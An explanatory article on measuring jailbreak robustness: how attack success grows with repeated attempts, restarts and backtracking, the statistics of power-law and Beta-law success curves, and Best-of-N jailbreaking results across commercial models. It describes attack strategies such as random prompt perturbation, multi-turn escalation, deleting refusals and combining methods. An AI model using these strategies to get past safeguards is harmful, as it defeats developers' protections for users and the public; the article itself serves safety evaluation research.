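# How jailbreak success grows with repeated attempts, restarts and backtracking, and what multi-turn safety training changes

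## Attempts, conversations and the meaning of an attack budget

A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as a direct prompting attack intended to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user and can only send messages and read replies.

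A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the hundredth try, or after the attacker deletes the refusal and rewords the last message. A measurement of a model's resistance to jailbreaks therefore has to include how many attempts and rewordings the attacker was allowed.

A model learns to refuse late in its training, during safety fine-tuning. In the first stage, pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and it picks up useful and harmful abilities together. Safety fine-tuning often involves two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example conversations with ideal replies, some of them refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards replies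 that the second model scores highly. These steps change how likely the model is to refuse, but neither reliably removes what it knows. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes developers training models to resist misuse even when the models possess potentially dangerous knowledge.

In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one prompt and gets one reply. A multi-turn attack approaches the harmful request over several messages in the same conversation. The early messages may be harmless background questions, and the real aim may appear only near the end, after the model has accepted much of the framing. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing such attacks, that many safeguards are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one message. *MultiBreak*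 (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, compared conversations with single adversarial prompts that had the same harmful aims, allowing one try each, and found that conversations could expose weaknesses the single prompts missed. However, one try gives the attacker six replies in a six-turn conversation and only one with a single prompt.

### Why the same prompt can fail and then succeed

A language model does not hold one fixed answer to each prompt. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software draws one of them, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply as the product of these steps:

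P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A refusal and a compliant answer can both have a non-negligible share of that probability. Sending the prompt again then draws another reply from the same distribution. The temperature setting controls how far the draws stray from the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle the reply never varies.

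Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models refuse harmful prompts across repeated runs. He tested 876 prompts on four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistency in the labelling model.

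Those figures include changes from refusal to a hedged partial answer as flips, and flips occur mostly on borderline requests. In a closer analysis of one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable and none of the self-harm requests were. The model refused most prompts every time. The per-attempt success rate (p), the chance that one try succeeds, therefore varies greatly between requests and may be close to zero for many of them.

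Sampling more replies to the same prompts can greatly raise the reported success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and sent them, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. The earlier study had reported a 31% success rate with one reply per prompt. With 50 replies per prompt at a high temperature, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The two studies used different judges (a judge is the classifier, model or person that decides whether a reply counts as a success for the attacker). The 83% illustrates the effect of resampling but is a poor measure of danger, because Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the prompts were not really harmful. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

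### Attempts, turns, retries, backtracking and restarts

As a harmless example, suppose a cookery school runs a chatbot that has been told to keep the school's lemon cake recipe secret, and a visitor wants that recipe. The recipe is the *request*. The visitor first asks what keeps a cake moist, then how lemon juice affects the batter, and the chatbot answers each question. Each message with its reply is a *turn*. On the third turn, the visitor asks for the school's recipe, and the chatbot declines.

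The visitor can now *retry* by asking again in different words, with the refusal still in the conversation. If that also fails, the visitor can *backtrack* by deleting both failed messages and both refusals, then sending a third version of the question. The conversation before this third version again ends with the friendly exchange about lemon juice, and the chatbot has no record of having refused. If this fails too, the visitor can *restart* by opening a new conversation with an empty history. Suppose this second conversation runs for three turns and ends with the recipe.

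An *attempt* is one complete try at a request, either a single prompt with its reply or, as here, a whole conversation. The visitor's success can accurately be described as coming on the second attempt, after one restart, in a conversation of three turns, or after eight replies from the chatbot (five in the first conversation and three in the second). A reader who saw only the successful transcript would count three turns and miss the five earlier replies.

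Programs that use a model commonly control which earlier messages it receives, so they can delete a refusal from the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, the interface keeps no memory between calls, and the calling program sends the full conversation each time. The model never receives anything the program leaves out. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead.

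Some papers divide these moves differently. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues use "restart" for rolling back to the first turn or any earlier one, which covers both restarting and backtracking as the cake example separates them. "Backtracking" is also the name of a defence. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to emit a special reset marker partway through an unsafe reply, after which the system discards the text so far and the user receives a fresh, safe reply. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) continues that line of work. Here, "backtracking" refers only to an attacker taking back a question.

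### What a success rate leaves out

An *attack budget* is the limit on the resources an attacker may use. The most common unit is the attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each attempt as a fresh run of the whole process, in which an attacker produces a prompt, the model replies and a judge scores the reply. The attack success rate at N attempts, written ASR@N, is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If 99 attempts at a request fail and one succeeds, ASR@100 counts that request as a success.

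A single number is seldom enough to describe the attack budget for a conversation. *MT-JailBench* defines a budget by limits on turns, retries, total interactions with the target model, and the number of different strategies the attacker may try. Ten interactions could be ten single prompts, two conversations of five turns, or one conversation of five turns with five retries, and these are not necessarily equally effective.

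A single reported "attempt" can include many prompts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports success per attempt for several kinds of attack on Anthropic's models. Against Opus 4.8, fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play framings succeeded in 0.17% of attempts, and an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal succeeded in 7.66%. But each fixed-disguise attempt is one prompt, while each rewriting attempt is a search of up to 96 prompts, with up to 12 rounds in each of 8 parallel streams. The study also tried six disguised versions of each of 7,826 requests, so the 80 successes cover at most 1.0% of requests, about six times the published rate. The rewriting attack still looks much stronger, but by a smaller margin than the two percentages suggest.

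Beyer and colleagues instead measure budgets in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), because some attacks use most of their computation before the model gives the reply that is judged. GCG, a well-known method, runs hundreds of search steps to find a string of characters to add to the prompt, then takes a single reply. Generating that reply accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation.

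The unit used to measure an attack budget can decide which attack looks better. Huang and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, which leaves the prompt alone and samples many replies under different settings. On a Llama 2 model, they reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for their method. Chouldechova and colleagues object that GCG got one reply per request, while the other method got 392, from which a scoring model picked the best. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success about 98% of the time. The objection is right if the budget is counted in replies, but GCG probably had the larger budget in computation. If one reply takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a GCG run, 392 replies take less than 4% of it. Both units are reasonable, so the two success rates alone show little about which attack is better.

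An attack budget can also be measured in working time, which is perhaps the most natural measure for skilled human attackers. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, on attacks that unlock a whole harmful process rather than a single reply, reported a 100% success rate across all the systems examined. But for some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, an improvement that the success rate did not reflect.

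A claim of "80% success" therefore cannot be interpreted without the attack budget. *MT-JailBench* reports that one multi-turn attack on GPT-5 succeeded on 81% of 159 requests when run as its designers intended, with up to 50 interactions per request. When Zhang and colleagues limited the same attack to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts, it succeeded on 46%.

The pattern also appears in prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for one model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. All three are accurate measures of how often the attack works, each for a different budget. A bigger budget does not always help. VentureBeat reported that an injection attack on the later Claude Opus 4.6 failed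 in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while in a graphical interface without extra safeguards its success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the two-hundredth.

### What training might change

Developers respond to attacks with adversarial training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as creating attacks meant to elicit harmful behaviour and then training the model to refuse them. For multi-turn attacks, developers typically use a language model as the attacker to generate whole conversations, which they pair with safe assistant replies. Fine-tuning on these synthetic dialogues teaches the model to reply safely even after a long, friendly lead-up.

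If the training works at all, an attack with a fixed budget will succeed less often afterwards. It is harder to determine whether training only makes each attempt less likely to work or also makes further attempts less useful.

The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. It gives the share of requests that a model has not yet complied with after a given number of attempts, before training and after two hypothetical kinds of training.

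| Attempts per request | Before training | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 65% |

Before training, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that still resist the attack. After training A, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to get the same result, but each further tenfold increase still halves the remaining share. This is roughly what would happen if training divided every small per-attempt success rate by ten. After training B, a tenfold increase breaks only a tenth of the remaining requests. Training A therefore changes the *level* of the failure curve, meaning the share of requests that still resist at a given budget, and B also changes its *slope*, meaning how quickly that share falls as the budget grows.

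Needing ten times as many attempts may be little more than a nuisance to an attacker who can automate them, but a flatter slope could put many requests out of practical reach. A developer who tests both models with ten attempts per request will not see this difference, because each will show the same 20% success rate.

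## How per-attempt probabilities add up to a success curve

In the invented table above, before training, every tenfold increase in attempts halved the share of requests that had not been jailbroken, so that share follows a power law. Repeated attempts at a single request cannot produce a power law if they are independent and equally likely to succeed. The pattern then appears only in the average over many requests, and it depends on how many of them are very hard to jailbreak.

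### One request

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all N attempts fail is:

failure after N attempts = (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 90% after 10 attempts, 37% after 100, and 0.004% after 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 attempts cuts the chance of failure by a bit more than half, while going from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by a factor of more than 8,000.

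When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN), which decays exponentially as N grows. The attacker will therefore probably fail with far fewer than 1/p attempts and almost certainly succeed with far more.

### Many requests of unequal difficulty

ASR@N is an average over a benchmark, and p differs between requests. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the requests have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with the share halving each time p falls tenfold. The table gives the share of requests in each group for which every attempt so far has failed.

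| Group | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% (half of requests) | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| p = 1% (a quarter) | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| p = 0.1% (an eighth) | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| p = 0.01% or less (the rest) | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| All requests | 65% | 33% | 16% |

The failure rate falls exponentially in every group with a single p, but in the bottom row it only halves with each tenfold increase in attempts. By 100 attempts, the easy half of the benchmark has been jailbroken, and further progress depends on requests whose failure rate has barely fallen. Since 10^(−0.30) is about one half, the failure rate in the bottom row falls roughly as N^(−0.30), where 0.30 is the slope.

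This explains why repeated attempts can produce a power law even though the calculation for a single problem predicts an exponential, a puzzle that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) posed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Two groups had reported such power laws the year before. Brown and colleagues had language models try mathematics problems thousands of times, and Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N, a jailbreak that sends many random variations of one request. In both cases, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts.

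Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the data problem by problem, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each curve fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. But they estimated each problem's curve from just two numbers, the attempts made and the successes among them, and that method returns a nearly exponential curve whatever order the successes came in. The jailbreaking runs also stopped at the first success or at 10,000 attempts, according to an appendix, which leaves little information about any one request's p. It is therefore safer to treat independent attempts with a fixed p as an assumption of the theory than as a finding from these plots.

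### Where the exponent comes from

The main result of the paper is a pair of theorems. Failure falls as N^(−a) if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(a−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. (The density measures how thickly the requests are packed around each value of p.) Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, a paper about problem solving, give a short derivation of the "if" half:

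1. Average the single-request formula over all requests: failure = ∫ (1 − p)^N × density(p) dp.
2. When N is large, only requests with p around 1/N or below still contribute. For these, the density is about c·p^(a−1), where c is a constant, and (1 − p)^N is about e^(−pN).
3. Substitute z = pN. The powers of N come out of the integral, and failure ≈ c·N^(−a) × ∫ z^(a−1) e^(−z) dz.
4. The remaining integral no longer depends on N. It is the gamma function, Γ(a), so failure ≈ c·Γ(a)·N^(−a).

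The failure rate after N attempts is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N, because the requests that have not yet been jailbroken are mostly these. Under the assumed density, that share is (c/a)·N^(−a), which has the same exponent as the failure curve and, for a between 0 and 1, a constant less than 13% too high.

If the density is flat near zero, the slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that requests are concentrated near a per-attempt success probability of zero. This seems to be the usual case, since Schaeffer and colleagues fitted slopes between 0.26 and 0.49 to Best-of-N text attacks on six commercial models.

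Some benchmarks produce no power law. If every request has the same p, the average falls exponentially, just as each request's failure rate does. If p varies but never drops below some minimum above zero, the average eventually falls exponentially too, because the requests at that minimum come to dominate it. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, with a curve that fell faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the average's decline.

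Schaeffer and colleagues can only conjecture why real benchmarks have the kind of tail that produces a power law. They suggest that benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a power law than about a less regular curve. Whatever the reason, the slope depends on the combination of model, attack, judge and set of requests, so the same model could have a different slope on a different set of requests.

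Curves of this shape could also arise because successive attempts are correlated, so that each new attempt adds less than an independent one would. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted the same mathematics and coding results with a model based on this assumption and with one in which difficulty varies between problems. Both fitted well, so a good fit to the average curve does not show which explanation is right.

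### The Beta law

Calculating actual numbers requires the whole distribution of p, including its behaviour near zero. Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The parameter a controls how strongly requests cluster near p = 0, and b does the same near p = 1. The average p, which is also ASR@1, is a/(a + b).

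The integral in step 1 then has an exact solution:

failure after N attempts = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

For large N the second bracket approaches N^(−a), which leaves the law that Feng and colleagues use for forecasting:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

The gamma function extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The exponent a is the slope, and the ratio of gamma functions sets the level. Levi had derived the same law for problem solving, but with a Beta distribution of failure probabilities, which swaps a and b.

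Feng and colleagues use Beta(0.4, 4) in their simulations, which gives an ASR@1 of 0.4/4.4, or 9%. The constant is Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) = 10.14/6 = 1.69. At 100 attempts, N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so the failure rate is about 1.69 × 0.158 = 27% and the success rate about 73%, compared with 74% from the exact formula. The approximation is much worse at 10 attempts, giving 33% when the true value is 41%. Replacing N with N + b + (a − 1)/2, a correction that Feng and colleagues derive for small budgets, removes this error.

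The next table compares three imaginary benchmarks with the same ASR@1.

| Attempts | Every p equal to 9.1% | Beta(0.4, 4) | Beta(0.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 72% |

A tester who tried each request once would see no difference between them. For a given average p, any spread in difficulty lowers the success rate at every budget above one attempt, because the extra successes on easy requests do not make up for the extra failures on hard ones. Between the two Beta benchmarks, the smaller a gives the slower growth. (A remark in the paper that a small a means rapidly growing risk has this backwards, as its own formula shows.)

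Differences in slope can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Feng and colleagues found that random text changes did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained attack model, on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted values of a were 0.37 for the text changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM.

Under the Beta distribution, if an attacker's first n attempts at a request all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is a/(a + b + n). For Beta(0.4, 4), this chance starts at 9% and drops to 2.8% after 10 failures and 0.4% after 100. It drops because the failures are evidence that the request was hard from the start, not because the request became harder.

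The average number of attempts needed for a first success is infinite whenever the slope is below 1, as Meir and colleagues point out for problem solving. A request with success probability p per attempt needs 1/p attempts on average, which is finite, but when requests are concentrated enough near p = 0, the average of 1/p across them is infinite. The average measured in a finite experiment will therefore tend to grow as the experiment allows more attempts.

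### Four ways training could change the curve

Safety training changes the per-attempt probabilities, so its effect on the success curve depends on which ones it changes and by how much. The following models are illustrations that start from a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution. How real models behave before and after training has to be measured.

| Attempts | Before training | Every p divided by 10 | One request in five impossible | More requests with very small p | Half the requests protected |
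|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 41% | 8% | 33% | 23% | 21% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 74% | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 89% | 77% | 80% | 85% |

**Dividing every p by 10** moves the whole curve to the right, as training A did in the earlier table, so 74% success takes 1,000 attempts instead of 100. After many attempts, about 2.5 times (10^0.4) as many requests still fail as before, and the slope stays at 0.4. Feng and colleagues find the same shift when they model live traffic in which only some messages are harmful. If a share h of the messages aimed at one request is harmful, hN replaces N in the law.

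Suppose training reduces p to exactly zero for a fifth of the requests, chosen without regard to difficulty, and leaves the others unchanged. Success can then never exceed 80%. Feng and colleagues include such a ceiling as an extension of their law, and Levi allows for a maximum success rate. At 10 attempts, this training only lowers success from 41% to 33%, and its value becomes clear only after many more attempts. No test can distinguish an impossible request from one with a tiny p. Even if 10,000 attempts at a request all fail, p could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level.

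**More requests with very small p.** The table models this with Beta(0.2, 4), which halves the slope from 0.4 to 0.2. Before training, a tenfold increase in attempts eventually broke 60% of the remaining requests, and now it breaks 37%. To get this result, training has to reduce small probabilities by a larger factor than big ones, which is a much stronger requirement than making every attempt ten times less likely to work. For example, squaring every p would halve the slope, because 1 in 10 would become 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in a million.

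**Half the requests protected.** Training may work well on some requests and not at all on others, perhaps because the training examples covered only certain topics. In the last column, p falls a hundredfold for a random half of the requests and is unchanged for the rest. Attacks succeed on the unprotected half first, and then the success rate rises more slowly. Between 10 and 1,000 attempts the average slope of this curve is 0.17, slightly below the 0.19 of the Beta(0.2, 4) column, so a tester with 1,000 attempts per request could easily conclude that training had lowered the slope. With more attempts, attacks begin to succeed on the protected half too, and the slope climbs back towards 0.4.

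A mixture can also mislead in the opposite direction. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, consider a failure curve that is the sum of two power laws, a steep one with a large constant and a shallow one with a small constant. The steep one dominates at small budgets and the shallow one at large budgets, so a forecast from early data would overstate the attacker's success.

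The ranking of the four models changes greatly with the number of attempts. Training that divides every p by 10 looks by far the best at 10 attempts, with 8% attack success against 21% or more for the others, but it is the worst of the four at 10,000 attempts.

These formulas assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to earlier replies, because the chance of success then changes from one attempt to the next. A whole conversation can count as one attempt if each restart is a fresh draw from the same process, but retries within a conversation cannot count as separate attempts.

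### Two ways to plot the same curve

Researchers usually plot these curves with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that a power law becomes a straight line. The quantity on the vertical axis varies. Schaeffer and colleagues, like Hughes and colleagues before them, plot −log(ASR), the negative natural logarithm of the success rate, whereas the Beta law describes 1 − ASR, the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded.

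| Success rate | 1 − ASR | −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 |

The share of requests that resist and −log(ASR) are nearly equal when success is close to 100%, so both versions of the law have the same exponent at large budgets. They differ widely at low success rates, because the share cannot exceed 1 while −log(ASR) grows without limit as success approaches zero.

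The choice of measure affects comparisons of a model before and after training, because training moves the curve into the region where the two measures disagree. Training A doubled the resisting share at every budget, which changed the level of 1 − ASR but left its slope at 0.30. When a line is fitted to −log(ASR) from the same table, the slope rises from 0.34 to 0.43, which would make it appear that training had made extra attempts more useful to the attacker.

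The slope of 1 − ASR can mislead at smaller budgets, because the power law holds only at large ones. When training divides every p in Beta(0.4, 4) by 10, the average slope of 1 − ASR between 10 and 1,000 attempts drops from 0.37 to 0.27 because the trained model has not yet reached the straight part of its curve. The slope of −log(ASR) stays almost the same, at about 0.45.

A comparison that avoids both problems is to ask how many attempts the attacker needs for a given success rate. Feng and colleagues propose reporting this number as a measure of robustness in its own right. It separates the models of training clearly:

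| Success rate to reach | Before training | Every p divided by 10 | More requests with very small p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 attempts | 180 | 110 |
| 75% | 115 | 1,160 | 3,700 |
| 90% | 1,170 | 11,700 | 361,000 |

When every p falls tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach each target success rate. With the lower slope, the multiplier grows with the target, from about 6 to 32 to more than 300. If one request in five is impossible, no number of attempts will reach a 90% success rate.

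## What Best-of-N experiments measured

The power law for jailbreaks was first observed in experiments. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker with no special skill could get past a model's refusals by sending the same request thousands of times with small random changes. No attempt depends on earlier results, so the attack closely matches the assumption of independence in the formulas above.

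### The design

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, excluding those about copyright and those that come with a supporting text. For each request, a program randomly altered the spelling and capitalisation while keeping the text readable, sent the result to the model at temperature 1, and passed the reply to a judge. The program stopped at the first reply judged harmful, or after 10,000 attempts. They tested eight models from 2024.

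GPT-4o judged the replies using HarmBench's grading instructions. An automatic judge is risky here because the chance of a false alarm grows with each attempt, just as the chance of a real success does. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, a run of 10,000 harmless replies would almost certainly end in a false alarm. The researchers therefore discarded replies that were very short or merely restated the request, then read every flagged reply. They counted a reply as a success if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete. When they rejected a flagged reply, they counted the request as a failure without making the remaining attempts, so the results may understate success at large budgets.

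The published curves are averages over simulated runs. Repeating the whole attack many times would have cost too much, so Hughes and colleagues shuffled the recorded attempts for each request 100 times, a form of bootstrapping. If the attack on a request first succeeded on attempt 1,000, the record contains 999 failures and one success. Shuffling moves that success into the first 100 attempts 10% of the time.

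This procedure overstates success at small budgets because shuffling can move a late success earlier but leaves a first-attempt success in place. For a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the shuffled records give an average first-attempt success rate of 4.7%.

### Success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts

The table gives the results for the six commercial models. The last column is the slope of −log(ASR) between 100 and 10,000 attempts, calculated from the success rates at those two budgets.

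| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 0.25 |

When each of the benchmark's 159 requests was tried once, unaltered, only one (0.6%) succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Testing with a single attempt would have made both models look almost perfectly safe.

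The 41% success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts includes the effect of shuffling. The slope of the published curve at that point implies that about 31% of requests were jailbroken within the first 100 attempts of the actual run. Shuffling does not affect the figures at 10,000 attempts, because every recorded success falls within those attempts.

The other two models were both Llama models. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests against one with 8 billion parameters, and on 52% against one with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The attack also worked when the researchers put the request in an image or a sound recording and varied that instead. After 7,200 attempts, success rates ranged from 25% to 88% for images and from 59% to 87% for audio.

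### The fitted law and its forecasts

Hughes and colleagues fitted each curve with the formula

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b and a level set by a, so ordinary linear regression can estimate both numbers. (In the Beta law above, a was the slope.)

They describe b as consistent across many models and a as varying widely. The table shows the difference in level, with success at 100 attempts ranging from 11% to 66%. But the values of b are only loosely similar. To halve −log(ASR), an attacker needs about 16 times as many attempts against Gemini 1.5 Pro, and between four and five times as many against GPT-4o-mini. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a true power law, because the exponent drifts as N grows.

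The law was still useful for forecasting. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted success after the full 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by an average of 15 points for the six models in the table, because success rose by that much between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

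The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that were jailbroken most often. One reason is that the procedure treats a request with no success in its first 1,000 attempts as unbreakable, because there are no successes to shuffle. When the researchers gave such requests a small assumed chance of success instead, the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, but the forecast for the same model with image inputs became 32 points too high. The forecasts depend heavily on the chance of success assumed for requests that have not yet succeeded, and the data contain the least information about those requests.

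Hughes and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, the attack may eventually succeed on every request, though they add that this needs testing at much larger budgets. The fit is not evidence for this, because N^(−b) shrinks towards zero for any positive b, so the formula predicts 100% success eventually, whatever the data look like.

### Where the successes come from

In each Best-of-N attempt, the program randomly varies the prompt and the model then samples a random reply. Hughes and colleagues ran several further experiments to separate the effects of these two sources of randomness.

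In one experiment, researchers sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied prompts succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as plain repetition. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one gain was 3.5-fold and the other 22-fold, but it is unclear which belongs to which because the paper's text and results table give different success rates for the two models. Varying the prompt also made the success rate rise more steeply with the number of attempts on every model.

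Plain repetition can succeed more often on less resistant models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, drew 100 replies to each unchanged request from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A judge model found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while simple keyword matching found at least one for 100%. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on how replies are judged.

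Hughes and colleagues also ran the full attack at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from the replies. Success at 10,000 attempts fell by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. When they repeated the plain request at temperature zero, success stayed flat as attempts increased for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. For most models, random changes to the prompt are therefore enough for the attack to work without randomness in the replies.

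The researchers next took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each another 100 times. At temperature 1, the text prompts worked again about 30% of the time, averaging about 15% on the two Gemini models and 45% on the two Claude models. At temperature zero, the average was only slightly higher, but the prompts split into those that nearly always worked and those that nearly always failed.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover reliable jailbreaks. That is a fair description of the prompts, but the successful ones worked again 30% of the time, which is high compared with what luck in the replies alone would produce. If all variations of a request were equally good, a prompt that succeeded on the thousandth attempt would be expected to work again about once in a thousand tries. The successful prompts must usually have been much better than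 typical ones, though nobody could say why. The researchers found no significant link between the kind of change and the content of the request, and models shown lists of successful and failed prompts could not tell them apart.

Biroli gives a formula for the two kinds of chance. Suppose the attacker tries N variations of a request and draws M replies to each, and let p now stand for the success rate of a single variation. Then

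chance that every reply fails = [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N

As an invented example, suppose that one variation in a hundred works 30% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.3% per attempt, so an attacker who tries 100 fresh variations once each has a 26% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks one variation at random and draws 100 replies to it has only a 1% chance, because 99% of variations never work.

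How much a prompt's variations differ in effectiveness seems to depend on the model. Biroli drew 300 replies to each of 100 variations of several hundred harmful prompts, using open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In the fitted distributions, most variations of a typical prompt had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B and a few worked well, while on Gemma 2 9B the variations were much more similar in effectiveness. Most of the variations were random noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so the results are only a rough guide to the effect of changing the text.

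A prompt that works 30% of the time is good enough for an attacker who needs a single answer, but much less useful to one who wants a jailbreak that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures this stricter kind of success, in which all k attempts have to succeed. At a 30% success rate, the probability of three successes in a row is 2.7%, so this measure falls with more attempts while ASR@N rises.

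### Some requests are hard for every model

Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took to succeed, then compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two pairs of runs on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, gave 0.78 and 0.86. The number of attempts before a first success depends so much on luck that even repeating the same experiment does not reproduce the order exactly, so the agreement between different models is strong by comparison.

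The simplest explanation is that models from different developers learn to refuse some topics more firmly than others, and that these topics are largely the same across models. Part of the agreement between models could also come from using the same judge for all of them, since a request whose answers the judge rarely counts as successful would look difficult for every model.

The number of attempts needed was spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in attempts broke a roughly similar additional share of the benchmark. Under the theory in the previous section, the average falls slowly only if difficulty varies this widely.

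### Combining attacks

These success rates come from one deliberately crude attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined it with a second known method, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to between 200 and 300. The second method alone had succeeded on 6% of requests. Across the four text models they tested with such combinations, the number of attempts needed fell by a factor of 17 to 85.

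The researchers got a similar result with Cygnet, a commercial system that adds several defences to a Llama model. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests, but it succeeded on 67% after they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A low curve for one attack can therefore be a poor guide to the next, and a defender who plans around a number such as "6,000 attempts" is relying on attackers not to improve their method.

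### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

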